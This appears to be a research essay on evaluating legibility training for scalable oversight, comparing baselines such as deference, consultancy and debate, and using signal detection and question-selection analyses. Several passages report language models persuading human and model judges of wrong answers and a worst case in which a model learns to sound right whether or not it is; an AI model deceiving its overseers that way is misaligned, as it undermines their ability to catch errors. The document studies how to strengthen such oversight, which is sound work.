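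Researchers could instead tell both models which answer to defend, but a model may argue differently for an answer it would not have chosen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared chosen and assigned answers in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models as judges. The judges were less accurate when a model argued for a wrong answer it had chosen than when it argued for one it had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a model gets wrong by itself are harder than average. A test with assigned wrong answers could therefore overstate how accurate judges would be when models make their own mistakes.

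A third option is to have a second model rewrite a fixed answer, as Kim and Lee's translator does. This keeps the answer almost exactly the same, but it tests a rewriting model, which may write differently from a model that has to find and explain the answer at the same time.

Researchers should also report the scores on all answers, because people who use the trained model will get all its answers, not just a matched selection. If a gain appears across all answers but not among the matched ones, it came from a change in what the model answers.

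### The gap closed

The gap closed expresses the judges' gain as a share of the distance to expert accuracy. In the symbols of the hypothesis (L for legibility-trained outputs, 0 for the baseline, E for experts):

gap closed = (*B*<sub>L</sub> − *B*<sub>0</sub>) / (*B*<sub>E</sub> − *B*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose judges score 72 percent with legibility-trained outputs and experts score 90 percent. The result then depends heavily on the baseline.

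| Baseline | Judges' score | Gain | Distance to experts | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 55% | 17 points | 35 points | 49% |
| Correctness-trained outputs | 65% | 7 points | 25 points | 28% |
| Prompted explanations | 69% | 3 points | 21 points | 14% |

All three percentages correctly describe the same experiment. The 49 percent reflects the full 17 points that judges gain from reading a model's explanation. Of those points, 10 come from reading the correctness-trained model's explanation, 4 from clear prompting, and 3 from legibility training. The 14 percent is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to pay for legibility training, because a prompt costs almost nothing.

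The smallest gain, 3 points, is the hardest to establish. With 1,000 independent verdicts per group, half of them on correct outputs, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7 points. Researchers who can fund only a few groups of judges should therefore spend most of their money on the comparison with prompted explanations.

The ratio also depends on how accurate the experts are. If they scored 80 percent instead of 90, the same 3-point gain would close 27 percent of the gap. When experts barely beat the baseline, a trivial gain can close most of the gap, and a little noise can push the ratio above 100 percent or below zero. The gain in points should therefore always appear beside the ratio.

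### Deference

Deference means accepting the model's answer without checking it, because the model is usually right. If 75 percent of outputs are correct, a judge who accepts everything scores 75 percent in plain accuracy but only 50 percent in balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy gives no credit for deference, but it can't show whether checking was worth the trouble. A person who could simply follow the model's advice benefits from judging it only if this leads to fewer mistakes. With *p* again for the share of outputs that are correct, and *a* and *f* for the shares of correct and incorrect outputs that judges accept, judging gives higher plain accuracy than deference when

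(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) > *p* × (1 − *a*)

To be more accurate than deferring to the model, which means accepting every answer, a judge has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose two judges both have a balanced accuracy of 72 percent, and the model is right 75 percent of the time. The first judge accepts 84 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of incorrect ones, which gives a plain accuracy of 78 percent, 3 points higher than deferring. The second accepts 74 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones, which gives 73 percent, 2 points lower than deferring.

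Deference becomes harder to beat as models improve. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the first judge's plain accuracy is 83 percent, 12 points worse than deference. The judging could still be useful, because following a dangerous recommendation can be much worse than ignoring a good one. With these numbers, judging does less harm overall than deference once wrongly accepting an answer is a little over five times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. A study of medical advice should state in advance what ratio it will use.

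This baseline matters because people who consult a model can be less accurate than the model alone. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people who questioned a model at length were right 71 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 75 percent. People who start out unsure also seem to have trouble judging when to defer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their initial answers, language models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but few judges in a sandwiching experiment are likely to be that confident.

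### What people gained by talking to a model

Bowman and colleagues compared people helped by a model against the same people working alone and against the model by itself. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions, with or without a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and others from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

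Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, and they learned the correct answer after each question. The top scorer without the assistant on each set, with 84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY, did far better than the others and also beat the model. The researchers left these two people out because they already had the knowledge or skill that sandwiching requires judges to lack, so the results are based on eight people.

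| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people's combined vote, without the model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined vote, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

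In accuracy, people with the model closed 55 percent of the gap between working alone and expert performance on MMLU, and 63 percent on QuALITY. They closed less of the gap between the model's best score and expert performance, 40 percent on MMLU and 37 percent on QuALITY. The baseline for deference should be the best score researchers can get from the model without human help, because prompting changes the comparison. On MMLU, people with the model were 18 points ahead of the model when the researchers asked it directly, but only 10 points ahead of it with the best prompting.

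On MMLU, four people without an assistant matched the model's best score by pooling their answers, weighted by confidence. A test of legibility training that pools verdicts from several judges therefore has to pool them in every baseline too.

People became much more confident with the assistant. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, more than their accuracy did. Even when the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81 percent of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, and did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

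People using the model did better than the model alone, so they can't have deferred to it on every question. Participants attributed this to how they questioned it. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant would contradict itself.

Recchia and colleagues later re-analysed the conversations and found, less encouragingly, that each additional message on MMLU was associated with 7 percent lower odds of a correct answer. Participants who ended with a correct answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In a second set of conversations from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages, and the odds fell by 15 percent per message. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may come from a simple strategy of answering the questions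 people knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. If people who scored 57.2 percent alone knew some of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, they knew about 43 percent. If they had instead taken the model's direct answer on the rest, and the model had been right on 57.2 percent of those questions, its average accuracy, they would have scored about 76 percent. That is almost exactly what they scored after long conversations. The calculation favors the strategy, because questions that people can't answer are often hard for models too. Still, a gain of this size could arise without anyone checking the model's reasoning.

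Conversation length is only indirect evidence for the strategy. People probably ask more about hard questions, which they would get wrong more often even if asking helped. All four participants answered the same questions, so comparing long and short conversations about the same question would partly remove this problem. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy. The calculation for MMLU also fits QuALITY less well, predicting 72 percent when people reached 76.8. On QuALITY, participants could check the assistant's claims by asking for quotations and looking for them in the story.

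The strategy has little promise for overseeing stronger models, because it relies on people knowing things the model doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models learn more. A test of legibility training can detect the strategy by measuring balanced accuracy and using judges working alone as a baseline. Suppose judges can settle 20 percent of outputs from their own knowledge, and 75 percent of outputs are correct. If they guess at random on the rest, both their plain and balanced accuracy are 60 percent. If they accept the rest, their plain accuracy rises to 80 percent, but their balanced accuracy stays at 60. They catch no additional errors, and they now accept the wrong outputs they would have rejected by luck.

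### Debate and ordinary consultancy

Debate helps judges in a different way, by giving them an opponent who has a reason to point out a text's mistakes. Researchers usually compare it with ordinary consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both used QuALITY questions with two possible answers. Only the advisers had the story, but software confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. Michael et al. recruited mostly university debaters to both argue and judge, and repeated the test with GPT-4 as the adviser. Khan et al. used only language models as advisers, with both people and models as judges.

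| Judges and advisers | Judges alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human advisers (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Human judges, GPT-4 as adviser (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Human judges, model advisers (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges, model advisers (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate did better than consultancy in three of the four comparisons. The exception may be because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74 percent when it defended a right one, whereas human advisers defending a wrong answer deceived them 40 percent of the time. Michael and colleagues expect consultancy to get worse as models become better advocates. Khan and colleagues found some evidence of this with model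 judges, which became less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate when the researchers selected the most persuasive of several arguments.

Debate also worked better than consultancy on a subject closer to medical advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and were more accurate after debates. Judges with mainstream views also became more confident in a wrong verdict more often after consultancies than after debates.

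Kenton and colleagues tested language models on nine tasks, comparing debate with consultancy and with a harder baseline in which the judge answered directly. Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks, so a comparison with consultancy alone would have made debate look successful everywhere. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics or general knowledge, debate gave little or no advantage over answering directly. When only the debaters had the relevant article, most judges did better with debate than without help, but better still when they could read the article themselves.

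Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat because researchers assign the model an answer to defend, so judges don't learn which answer it would have given. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, people can score 80 percent by accepting the answer it gives. When researchers make it defend the wrong answer in half the cases, accepting its answer scores 50 percent. Judges also hear only one side, so in half the cases nobody presents the argument for the correct answer. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

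Michael and colleagues chose this design because they wanted a worst case for training on human approval, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is, and because they wanted judges to start from even odds in both formats. The comparison is a useful test of whether debate protects people from a dishonest adviser, but it can't show that debate improves on the help people would ordinarily get from a model that is usually right.

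Some of debate's advantage may come just from judges hearing both sides. To test this, researchers can show judges a separate argument for each answer, from advisers who can't respond to each other. According to Recchia and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues found this "double consultancy" to be the strongest of the baselines they tried.

### Open consultancy

In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who always defers to it will be right as often as the model is. Kenton and colleagues found that their judge models were about equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. They also tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and another opposes it. In that setting, the judges recognised wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones somewhat less often.

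Because of this trade-off, the choice of score can decide which method ranks higher. In an invented example, a model is right 84 percent of the time. With open consultancy, judges accept 95 percent of its right answers and 85 percent of its wrong ones. With open debate, they accept 85 and 55 percent. Open consultancy then leads in plain accuracy, by 82 percent to 79, while open debate leads in balanced accuracy, by 65 percent to 55. A legibility-trained model could easily produce the same reversal if it made judges more suspicious of every answer.

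*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) describes a more demanding version, in which developers also train the model to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues included this training. Even so, Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

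Both versions of open consultancy are useful baselines for legibility training. The untrained version resembles the correctness-trained model's usual answer, except that the model is also told to argue for it. The trained version is closer to legibility training because it also rewards the model for convincing a judge, but it doesn't reward correctness separately or train a sneaky role. If judges did equally well with both kinds of training, the separate correctness reward and the sneaky role would have added nothing. If trained open consultancy led judges to accept more answers of every kind, while legibility training led them to accept more correct answers but not more incorrect ones, those two features would probably be responsible for the difference.

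The same experiment can also include debate. One model would argue that the page about the painkiller is sound and another that it isn't, and judges would then accept or reject the page. These judges should have the same total time as judges who read the page without a debate. Researchers could hold some debates about the correctness-trained model's answers and some about the legibility-trained model's, to learn whether legible writing still helps when an opponent points out the mistakes.

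## What judges believe before they read the answer

Even with a good baseline, an apparent gain can come from what judges already believe. The man reading about his mother's painkiller may think anything sold without a prescription is safe. He probably has some idea of how often AI systems are right about medicine. If he is taking part in a study, he may also suspect the researchers want him to catch the model making mistakes. Any of these beliefs can change his verdict even if he checks the page no more carefully.

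Random assignment gives each group of judges roughly the same mix of beliefs, so no group should start out much more trusting than another. But two models' answers can still appeal to the same belief in different ways.

### How each belief can distort the result

People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe and discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. If the man thinks the painkiller is harmless, he may dwell on the sentence about the millions of people who take it and skim the one about bleeding.

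Judges' beliefs about the question can also create an apparent benefit from legibility training. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, and judges accept a model's answer whenever it matches their own hunch, which is right 60 percent of the time. If they can always find the recommendation in the legibility-trained model's answers, their balanced accuracy on that model is 60 percent. If a third of the correctness-trained model's answers are so dense that judges can't find the recommendation and have to guess, their balanced accuracy on that model is about 57 percent. Legibility training then appears to raise accuracy by 3 points, even though no judge has weighed an argument. Strong beliefs can hide a benefit too, because a judge who is already sure of the answer has little reason to read the explanation.

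Beliefs about the model probably matter most when judges know little about the subject. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites psychological research that traces this bias to individual, motivational and organisational causes, as well as to the system's design. Two groups could therefore differ in automation bias because one worked under worse conditions. If legible answers look more professional, judges may also trust the model more and accept more of its answers, right or wrong. If judges already trust AI so much that they accept nearly everything from both models, the study can detect little effect from better writing.

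Judges also try to work out what a study is for. In one experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave participants a tutorial warning that the assistant sometimes makes things up and that long explanations can deceive. The advice is sensible, but it also shows participants that the researchers expect errors, and some may respond by rejecting more answers, whether correct or not. Judges who see both models' answers might guess that the tidier ones come from the improved model and accept them to be helpful, which would make the training seem to work better than it does. Judges who suspected that the tidy answers were a trap would reject more of them, which could hide a real improvement. Nobody appears to have measured how large these effects are in a test of legibility.

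### Telling better judgement from greater trust

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that each output gives the judge an impression of how sound it is. Correct outputs make a better impression on average than flawed ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The judge accepts an output if the impression is above some threshold.

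Discrimination, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression of a correct output and that of an incorrect one. In the simplest version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and *d*′ counts the distance in standard deviations. A second number, *c*, describes the threshold. With *a* and *f* again for the shares of correct and incorrect outputs that judges accept:

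*d*′ = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*a*) + *z*(*f*))

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 percent, 0.84 for 80 percent and 1.28 for 90 percent. A judge with a *c* of zero leans neither way, and one with a negative *c* leans towards accepting.

The table compares two groups of judges when 75 percent of the outputs are correct.

| | First group | Second group |
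|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 50% | 67% |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Threshold (*c*) | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| Plain accuracy | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.0% | 61.5% |

Suppose the first group read the correctness-trained model's answers and the second read the legibility-trained model's. Legibility training would seem to help by about 3 points if we measured plain accuracy, but to do harm by 3.5 points if we measured balanced accuracy. Since *d*′ is the same in both groups, the judges are equally good at telling sound answers from unsound ones, and the second group is only more willing to accept answers.

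Balanced accuracy depends on the judges' threshold as well as on their discrimination, and for a given *d*′ it is highest when judges lean neither way. A test should report both balanced accuracy and *d*′. Balanced accuracy describes the verdicts people reached, including the extra bad answers that trusting judges accept, while *d*′ better shows whether the text helped them tell good answers from bad ones.

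Trust can also shrink the accuracy gain from a real improvement in discrimination. If legibility training raises discrimination (*d*′) from 0.84 to 1.20 and judges have no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers, their balanced accuracy rises by 6.3 points. If they accept nearly everything from both models (*c* = −1.5), the same improvement adds only 2.7 points, which a study of ordinary size could easily miss.

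Researchers can separate the two quantities cleanly only if judges' impressions of correct and incorrect outputs vary by about the same amount. That may not hold for medical advice, where errors range from subtle to absurd. Researchers can check by asking judges for the probability that the output is correct, instead of a verdict. They can then compute *a* and *f* at several cut-offs, such as accepting anything above 50, 70 or 90 percent, and see whether judges do better with the legibility-trained model at every cut-off.

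If a judge accepts all 20 correct outputs, *a* is 100 percent and its *z* is infinite, so *d*′ has no finite value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the total, which makes this judge's share 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6 percent. The value of *d*′ depends on the judges as well as the text. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor attention, motivation and training among the reasons people miss signs of a problem, so a comparison of *d*′ between models needs similar judges working under the same conditions.

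### Questioning a model that is usually right

The first of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* measured how far people move towards a model's answer when they know that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that the assistant was right most of the time.

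Participants first gave a probability for each possible answer to a question. They then questioned the model for about seven minutes per question, without using the web, and gave new probabilities. The instructions recommended the ways of questioning that had seemed to help in the earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

Participants improved from 55 to 71 percent, still short of the 75 percent they would have scored by deferring to the model every time.

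The researchers measured the change in belief in log-odds. For a probability *p*, the log-odds is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, a move from 50 to 80 percent is equal to a move from 80 to 94 percent, because each multiplies the odds by four. Participants moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 on average when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50 percent would end at 82 percent when the model was right and at 69 percent when it was wrong. Participants could tell the two cases apart to some degree, but they still found the model's wrong answers more believable after a conversation meant to test them.

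Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Together with the overall score, this implies that they sided with the model about 82 percent of the time when it was right and 62 percent when it was wrong, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.6. Some of the 72 successes did not involve catching a mistake. In 20, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation, despite having given the wrong one earlier. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, combined information from different replies, or both. The rest included slips, lucky guesses and one case where a participant broke the rules by looking elsewhere.

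Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would counter confirmation bias by making people consider the alternative. These participants moved less towards the model's answer (1.07, against 1.60 for the others) and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Overall, they scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference between how far they moved towards right answers and how far towards wrong ones was not clearly larger either. The arguments may have made people more cautious without making them much better at recognising errors, though the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

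The participants who had not seen both arguments gave better calibrated probabilities, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. They trusted the model more, and it was usually right. A score that rewards calibration can therefore favour judges who trust the model, for the same reason that plain accuracy does.

### Looking for evidence after reading the answer

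In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants search the web, because people who can only question a model are limited to the information in its answers. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions, and participants again knew only that it was right most of the time.

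One group also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. This group scored 73 percent, and the group without the list scored 74 percent. Specialists had confirmed that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one point on its list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But they thought only about 40 percent of the points would help, and participants could not reliably tell which ones. A legibility-trained model that tells readers what to check may therefore not make them more accurate if most of its suggestions don't help.

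Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it than after only reading it, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The man with the page about the painkiller could become surer after confirming that the drug reduces fever, which is true but has no bearing on whether his mother can take it.

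Confirmation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that GPT-4's wrong answers reflected misconceptions that are common on the web, so anyone who researched the questions would have found support for those answers. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure how people's beliefs change when they research the same questions without seeing the model's answer.

The ten people in the experiment who worked with web search alone could have provided this comparison, but their scores varied widely. The average was 73 percent with a standard deviation of 12 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 64 to 82 percent. Reading GPT-4's answers could therefore have raised or lowered scores by several points. The researchers also recruited the ten separately instead of assigning them at random, so the groups could have differed in skill.

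The spread of the scores is more suggestive than the average. Of the ten people who had not seen GPT-4's answers, two scored 90 and 88 percent, better than all 106 who had, and two scored 50 and 58 percent, worse than almost all of them. Among the 106, the standard deviation was only 4 points in one group and 6 in the other, around an average close to GPT-4's own 75 percent. Deference would produce this pattern, because everyone who accepts all of a model's answers gets the same score. With only ten people in the comparison group, the pattern could also be due to chance.

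### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The information shown with a claim can change how much people trust an AI's verdict on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from answers the company's Gemini model had given to users. Trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7 percent of the time, while ordinary online raters averaged 75.1 percent without assistance.

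In the main experiment, ten separate groups of about 72 people rated sentences on which the fact-checker was less confident. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and the tenth saw two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Jain and colleagues analysed the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, where the fact-checker was right only 60.5 percent of the time.

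The table gives raters' accuracy on these sentences for three of the groups. For *d*′ and *c*, agreement with the fact-checker's verdict counts as acceptance, whether or not raters saw the verdict. The 45 percent follows from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | All sentences | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
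| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

When raters saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose by about 15 points if the fact-checker was right and fell by about 16 if it was wrong, mostly because they had become more willing to agree with it. Search results and quotations without a verdict raised accuracy when the fact-checker was right and did not measurably lower accuracy when it was wrong, so they seem to have improved discrimination. Raters over-relied on the fact-checker even when its confidence was added to the full output, and also when they saw only its overall verdict and confidence.

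This happened even though the researchers told the assisted groups that the fact-checker was still learning and could make mistakes, and put a caution above every fact-check. The unassisted group received no such warnings, so any difference between assisted and unassisted raters combines the effect of the information with the effect of the warnings.

The advantage of quotations over no assistance is tentative. Its *p*-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing nine kinds of assistance with one baseline. In a later round, when many raters had more practice, quotations no longer helped. Unassisted raters then scored 74.1 percent on the same 280 sentences, and the full output with confidence scores lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. A test of legibility training that runs for weeks should therefore compare early verdicts with late ones, since practised judges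 may gain less from clear writing or may trust it differently.

The comparison between quotations and verdicts suggests that legibility training may work better if it teaches models to point readers to evidence they can check, rather than to explain a conclusion persuasively. A medical answer has to include its recommendation, so researchers could instead test whether the order matters, by having some judges read the evidence and give a probability before they see the recommendation.

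People don't always over-rely on AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they adopted it in only 34 percent of cases where it was correct, and kept their own answer in 80 percent of cases where it was wrong. These rates give a *d*′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so people distinguished poorly between correct and wrong advice and leaned towards rejecting it.

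Many of these people had reached their own view first, and some were specialists, including dermatologists. Non-expert judges who can only guess have less reason to defend their own view, which may be why the participants in *Confirmation bias* leaned towards the model. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice and found no clear pattern in how well people told correct advice from incorrect advice or how readily they accepted it. Researchers testing legibility training therefore can't assume that better explanations will make judges more trusting or more discerning, and have to measure both.

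### Measuring and limiting the effect of prior beliefs

Judges should estimate the probability that an output is correct before and after they read it, as in *Confirmation bias*. One judge might go from 50 to 80 percent and another from 75 to 80. In log-odds, the first moved by 1.39 and the second by only 0.29. Researchers can average these changes separately for correct and incorrect outputs. If legibility training improves judgement, the difference between the two averages should grow, whereas if it only increases trust, both averages should rise together.

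Asking judges for a first probability has several limits. On the log-odds scale, a move from 90 to 99 percent counts about as much as one from 50 to 92, so a few judges who give extreme probabilities can dominate an average. Recchia and colleagues capped probabilities at 1 and 99 percent, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Asking for an early opinion can also change how people read. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance on it. A study could check for this by asking only a random half of its judges for a first probability and comparing the two groups' final verdicts. For some open-ended work, judges also have nothing to form an opinion about in advance. They can say whether a painkiller is probably safe, but not whether an experimental design they haven't seen is sound. Their first probability would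 then measure only trust in the model, unless they saw a one-line summary of the design before giving it.

Telling judges what percentage of the outputs is correct gives them all the same starting point, whereas one person might take "right most of the time" to mean 60 percent and another 95. But the percentage also affects how many outputs they should accept. If half of all outputs are correct, judges with a *d*′ of 0.84 who want as many right verdicts as possible should accept 66 percent of correct outputs and 34 percent of incorrect ones. If 75 percent are correct, they should accept 96 percent of correct outputs and 81 percent of incorrect ones. Their accuracy would then be 76.5 percent, barely above the 75 percent they would get by accepting everything. Judges have more reason to check the outputs when half are correct and the judges have been told so.

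*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews studies of tasks from quality control to reading dental images in which people adjusted their thresholds too little for how common the thing they were looking for was, and for the consequences of each kind of error. Judges who expect an AI to be right 90 percent of the time may therefore still accept too many answers after learning that half are wrong. To find out how much this matters, researchers can randomly assign judges to a set of answers that is 50 percent correct or one that is 75 percent correct, and tell each group the true share. A gain in *d*′ that appears in both groups is less likely to depend on what judges expected. Using the same share for both models also prevents judges from trusting one more because it is right more often, though people outside the experiment would learn about that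 difference and act on it.

To hide which model wrote an answer, researchers can give judges the same instructions for both models and present the answers in random order under neutral labels. Judges may still recognise a model by its style, as the expert panel might, and could learn to sort the answers into two types within an hour. Giving each judge answers from only one model avoids the direct comparison but requires more judges, and the two groups can come to trust the answers to different degrees as they read. At the end, researchers can ask judges what they thought the study was about and whether some answers seemed to come from an improved model. Hiding that an AI wrote the answers would remove automation bias more thoroughly, but the study would no longer test how people judge a model they know they are using.

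Further evidence supports screening judges with a test of the subject instead of asking about their background. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants' reported experience in medicine, law or constructed languages did not significantly predict the probability they gave to correct answers. But people who confidently hold false beliefs also fail such a test, so it can admit them as non-experts. An "I don't know" option would help researchers separate them from people who have no view.

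Paying people for accuracy has helped little. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, half of the participants knew they could earn £6 if an AI model improved by imitating how they had questioned the assistant, and they did no better than the rest. This was a weak test because the bonus didn't depend directly on their own answers. In the second experiment, later participants earned $15 for each correct answer, and their research still made them more confident in GPT-4's mistakes. Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they reached 80 percent accuracy. Unassisted raters improved from 61 to 67 percent on the sentences where the fact-checker was wrong, but overall accuracy did not rise significantly in any group. Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

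The payment scheme can itself encourage deference. If three-quarters of the outputs are correct and every right verdict earns the same amount, a judge who accepts everything without reading collects three-quarters of the available bonus. Paying three times as much for rejecting an incorrect output as for accepting a correct one removes this advantage, because accepting everything and rejecting everything then earn the same. This works only if judges understand the scheme, and it will probably shift their thresholds for accepting an output less than the arithmetic implies, because people respond too little to the costs of errors.

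## How the selection of questions can distort the result

A study of medical advice might start with 500 questions and test judges on 150 of them. Researchers have good reasons to drop the rest. Clear writing can't help much with a question that any layperson can already answer, and a question that divides the experts has no agreed label for scoring the judges. But the rule that picks the 150 can produce an apparent gain by itself, or limit a real gain to an unusual sort of question. Researchers testing legibility training are likely to use at least one of four such rules, or filters:

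- keep questions that non-experts got wrong in a pilot;
- keep questions on which experts agree;
- keep questions that the model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others;
- keep questions for which someone could write a persuasive wrong answer.

### Questions that non-experts got wrong

If a sandwiching experiment keeps only the questions that people missed in a pilot, new judges will score higher on them than the pilot group did, even without help. The selection is meant to find questions that judges do poorly on alone, but people miss questions partly through bad luck, and the new judges won't all have the same bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

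Suppose judges have a 50 percent chance of getting each question right. Three pilot judges try each question, and the researchers keep only the questions that at least two of them get wrong.

| Pilot judges who were right | Share of all questions | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | Yes |
| One | 3/8 | Yes |
| Two | 3/8 | No |
| Three | 1/8 | No |

The selection keeps half of the questions. No pilot judge was right on a quarter of these, and one in three pilot judges was right on the rest, so pilot accuracy on the kept questions is ¾ × ⅓, or 25 percent. New judges score 50 percent on the same questions without help. If they learned nothing from reading the legibility-trained model's answers, a comparison with the pilot would still show a gain of 25 points. With experts at 90 percent, the researchers would report that legibility training had closed 38 percent of the gap between non-experts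 and experts.

Real questions differ in difficulty, so the filter does find some harder ones. Suppose judges are right 30 percent of the time on half of the questions and 70 percent of the time on the other half. On the questions kept by the same filter, pilot judges then score 21 percent and new judges score 39 percent. The kept questions are harder than average, but the apparent gain of 18 points still comes from luck. Adding pilot judges reduces the problem slowly. In the coin-tossing case, pilot accuracy on the kept questions would be 36 percent with nine pilot judges, still 14 points too low.

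Researchers can fix this by using the pilot verdicts only to choose questions, then recruiting new judges and randomly assigning them to the baseline or to the legibility-trained model's answers. Scores rise by the same amount in both groups, so the difference between the groups doesn't change.

A question can also look hard because its label is wrong, and using new judges doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 5 percent of labels are wrong and judges are right about 60 percent of the time. On the mislabelled questions, judges appear to be right only 40 percent of the time, so the filter keeps a larger share of these questions, and they make up about 9 percent of the final set. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, when they used language models to remove easy items from four language-understanding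 datasets. In the two datasets that recorded individual annotators' labels, filtering with stronger models left items on which the annotators had agreed less. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that collecting examples that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. The same is true of collecting questions that people fail. A new expert panel can check a random sample of the kept and dropped questions to estimate how much of the apparent difficulty comes from bad labels.

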